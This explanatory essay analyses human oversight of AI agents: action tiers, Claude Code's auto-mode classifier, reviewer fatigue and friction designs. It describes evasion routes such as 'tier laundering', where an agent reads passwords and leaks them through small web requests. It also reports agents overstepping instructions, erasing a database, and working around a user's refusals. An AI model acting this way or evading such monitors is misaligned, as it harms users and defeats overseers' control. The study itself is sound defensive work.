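*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) adds a fourth tier for catastrophic or irreversible actions, which the agent may not take unless several people authorise them. In finance, the agent could read a balance automatically, pay a scheduled bill with notice and make a large transfer with approval, but could not sign a contract. Refunds need approval by default, which could overwhelm a shop that issues hundreds of £10 refunds a day. Bahidika presents these tier assignments as starting points for each organisation to adjust.

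Bahidika then tried the framework on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Of 1,449 incidents, 177 had the labels needed to assign a tier.

| Tier | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 121 | 68% |
| Notify | 9 | 5% |
| Approve | 6 | 3% |
| Forbid | 41 | 23% |

These shares are weak evidence of whether the tiers would work, because the framework grades actions by stakes and reversibility, while the pilot graded incidents by the system's autonomy and the harm that occurred. The pilot put every incident with tangible harm in the "forbid" tier, so the 23% is just the share of incidents with tangible harm. An organisation has to choose a tier before it knows the outcome, but under the pilot's grading the same payment could fall in the lowest or highest tier depending on whether it happened to cause harm.

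Bahidika also estimated that, if perfectly enforced, the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41 harmful incidents. The other 15 involved systems with low autonomy. Bahidika placed them in the "notify" tier for this estimate, although the pilot's scoring grid puts them in "forbid". Moving these 15 to "notify" would cut the share of forbidden cases from 23% to 15%.

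Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action. If the database's annotators used the label the same way, the 15 low-autonomy cases, more than a third of the harmful incidents, happened despite human approval.

The annotators agreed fairly well on the resulting tiers. Pairs scored 0.58 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, though one pair had only eight incidents in common. So people can apply the labels with some consistency after an incident.

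### Harmless steps that add up

A rule applied to one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Bahidika calls this tier laundering. In Bahidika's example, an agent reads a file of passwords and then sends 25 small web requests. Reading a file is routine, and so is each request, but together these actions may send the passwords outside the company.

The threshold formula has the same weakness. Suppose a forger splits a £9,000 bill into ten invoices of £900, and each has an estimated 0.3% chance of being wrong. The expected loss on each is £2.70, less than the £4 cost of a check, so the desk pays without checking. But if all ten rely on the same forged account, they will be right or wrong together. The expected loss on the batch is £27, and one phone call would be enough to check all ten.

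Bahidika's proposed remedy keeps a running count of an agent's changes, externally visible actions and reads of sensitive material, and compares its recent actions with known harmful patterns. The next action gets the highest tier required by its own type, a matching pattern or an exceeded limit. For example, an agent that had just read the password file might need approval for a web request that would normally run without it.

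Nobody has tested this detector, as Bahidika acknowledges, and long, legitimate jobs could also exceed its limits. A simpler safeguard is an action budget, which caps the money, tool calls or time an agent can use before a person renews its authority. On the payments desk, a daily limit per supplier would catch the split invoice even if nobody recognised the pattern.

### Claude Code's auto mode

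Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Auto mode hands most of the approvals to an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with three tiers:

- Reading files, searching and other actions that can't change anything run without a check, as do narrow commands that the user has chosen to allow.
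- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because version control lets the user review them later.
- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action. The model then reasons about the same material and may clear the action.

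The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that they can't influence what the classifier approves. It also hides the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This partly addresses AWS's objection to using language models for this job, although AWS would still want fixed rules to make the final decision.

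Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

| Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses additional dangerous actions. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose they make up 100 of every 100,000 actions. The second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms and misses about ten additional dangerous actions. If each missed action costs £4,000 on average, the second stage is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs more than about £5. If dangerous actions are ten times rarer, that threshold falls to about 50p.

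A single false alarm usually costs much less than £5, because Claude tries another approach. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks a person. A session would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore keeps false alarms from bringing back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

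The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude anything nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. An agent can be confident, and correct, about what a command will do and still not know whether the user wanted it.

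Anthropic has since added some fixed rules. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier also receives information about which files have unsaved changes, because the same command may be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

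### Evidence from auto mode in use

Auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August 2026. To support the change, Anthropic cited a study and an analysis of real sessions from May and June. In the study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. In the analysis, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

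The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Because the comparison includes only flagged sessions, its result could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 in auto mode. These flagging rates are hypothetical, but without the real ones the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

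Outside groups have also tested auto mode, in cooperation with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo shared and a second set Apollo withheld. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

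Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions in web pages and other content could hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when the newest Claude models ran without permission checks, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The 720 attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be.

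### A score that sets how much people read

Auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether a person needs to look. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, used a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each one there. In the trial's AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

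Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's three main analyses. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut reading workload by 44.2%. If workload means the number of readings, that reduction implies that about 12% of scans in the AI group had a second reader.

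Screening that detects more cancers could still miss dangerous ones, so the trial followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
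|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University, which ran the trial, describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

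It is also unclear whether women will live longer as a result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But as Sánchez points out, none of the three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

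The design is suitably cautious, given how serious an error would be. Even at the lowest score, one radiologist still read the images, so a wrong score could remove only the second reader. That safeguard matters because risk scores also miss many of the cancers that screening misses. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an older version of a commercial system gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version gave its top score to more of the screen-detected cancers (93.5%) but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%).

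*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which used an AI score only to add review. Two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough score then went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. A falsely low score therefore can't reduce scrutiny, but this design doesn't save readers' time, as MASAI's did.

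The payments desk could copy either approach. It could send low-scoring payments to two clerks and the rest to one, or have a clerk check everything and use the score to trigger a phone call to the supplier. MASAI's results don't show how well either would work, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial tested both kinds of help together, so the gain in detection may come more from the markings than from assigning one or two readers.

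### Meta's higher threshold for removing posts

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company was changing its automated filters on Facebook and Instagram to require "much higher confidence" before removing a post. The filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations, and for less serious ones Meta would wait for someone to report the post. He acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

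This threshold determines whether a post is removed or left up. A doubtful post of the less serious kind stays online unless someone complains, whereas the payments desk sends a doubtful payment to a clerk. Raising the threshold for posts therefore leads to fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations, without necessarily adding any human review.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop in enforcement mistakes in the United States at 50%, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 75%. But a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its filters are no more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%. If removals and mistakes both halve, the share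 of removals that are wrong stays the same. The digital-rights group SMEX similarly argued that the numbers improved partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

Error rates also depend on the choice of denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. That total includes hundreds of billions of items, most of which nobody considered removing. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply that roughly one removal in ten was wrong, with more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The second rate is more informative to someone whose post was removed, because it counts only removals.

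Meta's wrongful removals more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025, although the company described its rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that a company that removes more posts at the same accuracy will make more mistakes. Meta estimates accuracy from samples that people label by hand, and it acknowledges that the labellers sometimes err and that the measure doesn't yet cover every kind of enforcement.

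To judge the new threshold, Meta would also have to count the harm from posts it now leaves up. It reported that the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged for most problem areas in the first quarter of 2025. By the third quarter, according to Particle.news, measured prevalence had risen for adult nudity and sexual activity. A wrongly removed post can be restored on appeal, though perhaps too late for its author, but a threat or a private image may do lasting harm before anyone reports it. That is a reason to keep a lower confidence threshold for removing the most harmful kinds of post.

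## What human reviewers catch

In practice, the catch rate, d, varies with how often errors occur, what the clerk can see and how many requests the clerk has already handled.

### How approval fails

Reviewers may accept a finished proposal instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. For example, a clerk who reads "matches order" beside an invoice may never open the order.

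Reviewers are more likely to approve decisions unread when errors are rare. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, a clerk who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time, and weeks may pass before anyone complains. A manager can't easily spot this from approval rates, because even a perfect clerk would approve 99% of payments.

Reviewers also work in a hurry and with little context. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee had approved an action, then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. Another couldn't tell what the main agent's helper agents were doing. A third, three hours from a deadline, planned to read nothing and test the result instead.

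Approval fatigue adds to these problems. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Only 47.7% thought they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

Reviewers check some requests more carefully than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but it won't help much against a forged invoice designed to look routine.

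### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest test of approval prompts is the study that Anthropic cited in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers believed it was a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

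The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is relevant to a common plan, in which software filters the actions and a person checks what gets through. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5%. If the testers had caught these as often as the rest, they would have stopped about 16. Together, the two checks would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. An organisation therefore can't assume that a reviewer will catch the usual share of what its software misses.

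Testers also got worse during the session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A similar decline on the payments desk would make review cost more than it saves. The average unrecallable payment has an expected loss of £40, so a £4 check prevents an average loss of £6.80 if the clerk catches 17% of errors, but only £2 if the clerk catches 5%.

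Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the main reason they caught so few. More breaks might have prevented some of the drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, but testers would still have missed most of the commands.

The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to human reviewers in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the study to justify a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer whose project was at risk might have read more closely and known which commands to expect. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

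Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study measures how people respond to a single, unexpected danger and can't show whether they become more careful after a mistake. Recruiting more testers wouldn't address these doubts, which are about the setting. Sampling error alone puts the catch rate between roughly 12% and 16%.

Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous one. Auto mode caught 89% of the commands in this experiment, which were obviously dangerous, and 83% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but the experiment suggests that few people do, at least when the work isn't their own.

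### Single actions and whole plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work.

The difference between the two rejection rates doesn't prove that people read plans but ignore individual requests, because the right rates may also differ. If 3% of actions were unwanted and 39% of plans needed changes, a perfect reviewer would produce these same rates. Most of the individual requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, and users may send back a plan because they prefer another approach.

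Still, the 39% shows that many people will stop an agent when they have something to disagree with. The user sees a plan once, before the agent has done any work, and it usually explains what the agent is trying to achieve. A request to run one command may be the fortieth that hour, and the user has to work out what it is for. On the payments desk, a plan to "pay these 250 invoices on Friday, including three to accounts that changed this month" is much easier to question than 250 separate requests that each show an account number.

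Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. An organisation that measures its catch rate only on the requests people still answer will miss this effect.

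### Letting people write the rules

People who tire of answering the same question could answer it once in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

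One group approved or denied every action. A second group handled only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review first | Rules written in advance |
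|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

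The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to them during the day, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants personally approved about 90% of the overreach that got through.

The participants' choices about private information are the hardest to defend. None of the assigned tasks required the assistant to read private messages or bank transactions, so choosing "never" would have blocked both without hindering the tasks. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what would come up, so keeping the option open was understandable. But they then approved 65% of requests to read bank transactions and 74% of requests to read private messages.

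Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a participant said in a questionnaire that the assistant should never take a particular action, then chose "ask" for that category and later received a request for that action. Participants approved 24 of these requests. Those in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control, so a survey of reviewers' confidence would not have revealed the difference in protection.

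It isn't clear why the people who wrote rules approved more. They answered only the requests that their own rules sent to them, so the approval rates cover somewhat different situations. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group instead of at random. The result was similar in the original random sample alone, although only 16 people in it had written rules.

This experiment offers no evidence that filtering out harmless requests makes people more alert or improves their judgment on the rest. The automated reviewer filtered well, allowing eight necessary actions to run and passing all seven overreach actions to a person. Yet people with fewer harmless requests to answer blocked slightly less overreach than people who answered everything. The gap is small enough to be chance, and about two minutes of decisions may not be enough to tire anyone.

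Participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Several differences could explain this. More than a third of Yan's actions were overreach, so participants had reason to expect it, whereas a tester met one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while the testers had to interpret a command. The stakes differed too, and some participants may have been glad of $12 travel insurance they hadn't requested, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

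### When more review makes things worse

A tired reviewer may miss an error that a fresh one would have caught, so every unnecessary request could reduce protection later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this effect with a simple fatigue function. If a reviewer has already handled ℓ requests, the chance r of catching a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

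The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C requests. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

A clerk with a capacity of 25 who has already handled 60 payments has a 30% chance of catching a wrong one. If an automated filter had removed half of those payments, the clerk would have handled 30 and the chance would be 90%. The filter doesn't help if it also removes the wrong payment.

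Turan combined this function with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen because they were difficult cases. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions ran without review when the threshold was high, and a low threshold overloaded the reviewer, which then approved them.

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. The best escalation rate was also below 100% for the other two capacities tested, 10 and 50.

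But Turan acknowledges assuming the effect of fatigue rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, and the result largely follows from assuming a steep enough fall in the catch rate. The model's results are also optimistic because it assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Turan also labelled two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, so the 64% figure is not a guide to how much a payments desk should escalate.

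Anthropic's figures support the idea that reviewers' performance declines, but using them can change whether fewer reviews catch more errors. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 payments in one sitting, catching 17% of the errors among the first 50 and 5% of those after that. If the errors are spread evenly, reviewing all 200 catches 8% of them, while reviewing only 50, chosen at random, catches about 4%. The tired clerk still catches some errors, so cutting the reviews to 50 makes the desk less safe unless it selects riskier payments that contain at least 47% of the errors.

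A filter therefore needs to escalate few cases and reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores that coding agents gave when reviewing their own work barely separated the two. A filter based on such scores would reduce the clerk's workload without directing the clerk's attention to the errors.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than newer users do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns. Anthropic takes this to mean they are still supervising it and step in when something goes wrong.

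Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake, so the interruption rate may overstate how often they catch one. In 32% of the 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they add context or make corrections in only about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many harmful actions these interruptions prevent, or how many the same users would have stopped by approving each step.

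Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of habits. In their survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 40.2% sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. Only 30.8% reviewed changes step by step.

Watching an agent work can be effective when it edits a document, because the user can stop it halfway and reverse the changes. It offers little protection against an action that takes effect at once. The agent that erased PocketOS's database did so with one command, so an engineer could have stopped it only by reviewing the command before it ran. The same is true of a bank transfer that can't be recalled.

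Agents can also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, but users are at least well placed to choose between approaches.

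### Where to spend review

About two of the 200 unrecallable payments the payments desk makes each month are wrong, for an expected loss of £8,000. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's testers, 17% for the first 50 checks and 5% after that, and assumes the 50 payments with the lowest confidence scores contain 70% of the errors. Clerks may catch errors at different rates from software testers and would spread the checks over a month, so the table is useful only for comparing the rows.

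| What the clerk checks | Errors stopped | Losses prevented | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 payments at random | 4.25% | £340 | £200 |
| All 200, as they arrive | 8% | £640 | £800 |
| The 50 riskiest | 11.9% | £952 | £200 |
| All 200, riskiest first | 13.4% | £1,072 | £800 |

Checking the 50 riskiest payments is the best of these options. Checking the other 150 as well would cost £600 and prevent another £120 of losses. If the desk insists on checking everything, it should at least start with the riskiest payments, because that prevents £432 more in losses at no extra cost.

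Even the best row in the table leaves nearly nine in ten errors uncaught, so the desk would gain more by improving the check. The hypothetical £10 phone call to the supplier stops 90% of the wrong payments it is used on. Calling about the 50 riskiest payments would stop 63% of all errors, preventing £5,040 of losses for £500. Other ways of making reviewers stop and think vary in how well they work, but the desk can fund them with the money saved by dropping 150 cursory checks.

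The kind of question reviewers are asked matters as well as the number. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that software can't replace people in security decisions because users' instructions are imprecise and only the user knows some of the necessary information. They add that an attacker who can fool an agent may also fool the model that checks it. All 21 agent products they examined involved people in security in some way, and 15 asked for approval while the agent was running.

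That survey dates from April 2026, before auto mode became Claude Code's default, and the popularity of approval prompts doesn't show that they work. Wang and colleagues themselves complain that prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". But their point about missing information is persuasive. A clerk may know that the company is disputing a supplier's bill when neither the invoice nor the order mentions it, and improving the model wouldn't supply that fact.

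So the desk should use software to look for mismatched totals, altered account numbers and duplicate invoices, and ask clerks about things the software can't check. Asking a clerk "Do we still want to pay this supplier in full?" is more useful than asking "Approve payment 1,182?". The desk should forbid outright any action that nobody would ever want, such as paying an account on a fraud list. Yan's participants show what can happen when people keep the right to decide such cases later.

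Salerno and colleagues suggest that the request should show whether and how the action can be undone, and should let the reviewer reject a whole approach as well as a single step. One interviewee had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee was left unsure whether it was respecting the refusals. A clerk who rejects a payment to a new account needs to be able to stop the same money from being paid in three instalments.

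They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be clicking out of habit or under pressure. If the desk's software inferred from the clerks' clicks that payments to a certain supplier were always acceptable, a month of inattentive approvals might become a permanent rule. A clerk should make any such rule deliberately, with its limits shown on the screen.

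For most of the desk's work, a person is probably most useful reviewing the weekly payment plan, where one careful look can cover hundreds of payments. But if the clerk approves the plan on Wednesday and a forger changes a supplier's bank details on Thursday, Friday's payment will go to the wrong account. The desk should therefore void the approval for any payment whose amount or account has changed since the clerk saw it, and ask the clerk to review only that payment again.

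## Kinds of deliberate friction and the evidence for them

An added step has to suit the mistake it is meant to prevent. A phone call to the supplier can expose a forged invoice because it gives the clerk information that the forger doesn't control, but it would be a slow way to catch an extra zero typed by the clerk. The table pairs five common failures with a step for each.

| Failure | Friction | At the payments desk | How it can fail |
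|---|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as an extra zero | Confirmation | The clerk retypes the amount before paying | People confirm out of habit |
| Over-reliance on the system | Deciding first | The clerk picks the matching order before seeing the system's choice | People reject good advice as well as bad |
| Haste or manipulation | Delay | The desk holds the first payment to a new account overnight | Nobody uses the time to check |
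| Inattention | Written reasons | The clerk notes what shows that the account is genuine | People paste in the same sentence each time |
| One person's error or dishonesty | A second person | One clerk adds the account and another releases the money | The second person relies on the first |

Designers can also change what the system shows. *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, by La Rosa and Beretta, describes systems that offer several answers or none, present arguments for opposing options, or show similar past cases. The payments system could, for example, display a supplier's last three invoices beside the new one. But La Rosa and Beretta note that most experiments on friction pair one person with one AI system in a controlled setting, and that data from real workplaces are lacking. The experiments are therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how many errors a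 design will prevent in a particular office.

### Confirmation and the extra click

Confirmation prompts work on slips because the person already knows the right answer. A clerk who sees "You are about to pay £40,000" may remember that the invoice was for £4,000. The same message does not help a clerk who believes that a forged account number is real. It also does little to help a clerk who has stopped reading. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in this kind of prompt. Retyping the amount is probably better than clicking "OK", since it is hard to do without looking at the number.

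An extra click can also discourage people from using AI when they don't need it. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 100 people who answered multiple-choice questions in four subjects and could press a button to see a language model's answer. The researchers randomly assigned 53 of them to a friction group and gave everyone a short quiz first. If someone in the friction group beat the model's average in a subject, a second button appeared whenever they requested the model's answer in that subject, with text asking whether they really wanted to see it and showing how often they and the model were right.

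| Subject | Model's accuracy | Friction group members who got the extra click | Accuracy without friction | Accuracy in the friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 of 53 | 40% | 46% |
| Elementary maths | About 30% | 49 of 53 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 of 53 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | About 90% | None | 67% | 67% |

The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often in all four subjects, but its accuracy didn't change significantly in any of them, even in foreign policy, where the model was usually wrong.

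In biology, the group that got the extra click in other subjects consulted the model less often than the other group, even though nobody got the extra click there and the model was much more accurate than the participants. Collins and colleagues suggest that warnings about the model in one subject may have lowered people's opinion of it in others, or raised their confidence in themselves. Similarly, if a payments desk warned clerks that its system was less reliable on foreign invoices, they might begin to ignore its advice on domestic ones.

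The experiment also can't separate the effect of the click from the effect of the message that came with it. One participant said the prompt was a major factor because it showed how much better they were than the model. If the information caused most of the effect, the desk could display the system's record for each type of invoice without requiring the extra click.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

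A clerk who sees the system's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are ways of making people think for themselves. For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options.

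A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs made people decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to ask for it. The sixth design gave people no AI help. Each person used two designs, chosen at random.

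The table shows the results for the first choice, finding the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On questions where the AI was wrong, people without it did six times as well as people who saw its advice immediately. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. They didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait. Small differences between them could have gone undetected, however.

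Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so if forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues don't report this comparison, and the difference could be chance, but a real drop would matter a great deal where the AI is rarely wrong.

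If forcing changed clerks' decisions by the same amounts on 1,000 payments that can't be recalled, ten of them wrong, clerks would stop about two more wrong payments and about 50 more good ones. In the table, deciding first costs an assumed extra £4 per payment, a missed error £4,000 and stopping a good payment £100. In the right-hand column, the desk also has a risk score that puts all ten errors among the 100 riskiest payments.

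| | All 1,000 payments | The riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra losses prevented | £7,600 | £7,600 |
| Cost of wrongly stopping good payments | £4,950 | £450 |
| Cost of clerks' extra time | £4,000 | £400 |
| Net result | £1,350 lost | £6,750 saved |

Figures from a quiz about meals are not a sound basis for a budget. But the same friction can lose money when applied to every payment and save money when applied only to a well-chosen tenth of them.

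People's opinions are a poor guide to choosing a design. Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. A manager who chose a design from a satisfaction survey could easily pick the one that let the most errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, both groups gained by similar amounts (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%). The unequal benefit seems to depend on how hard the task is.

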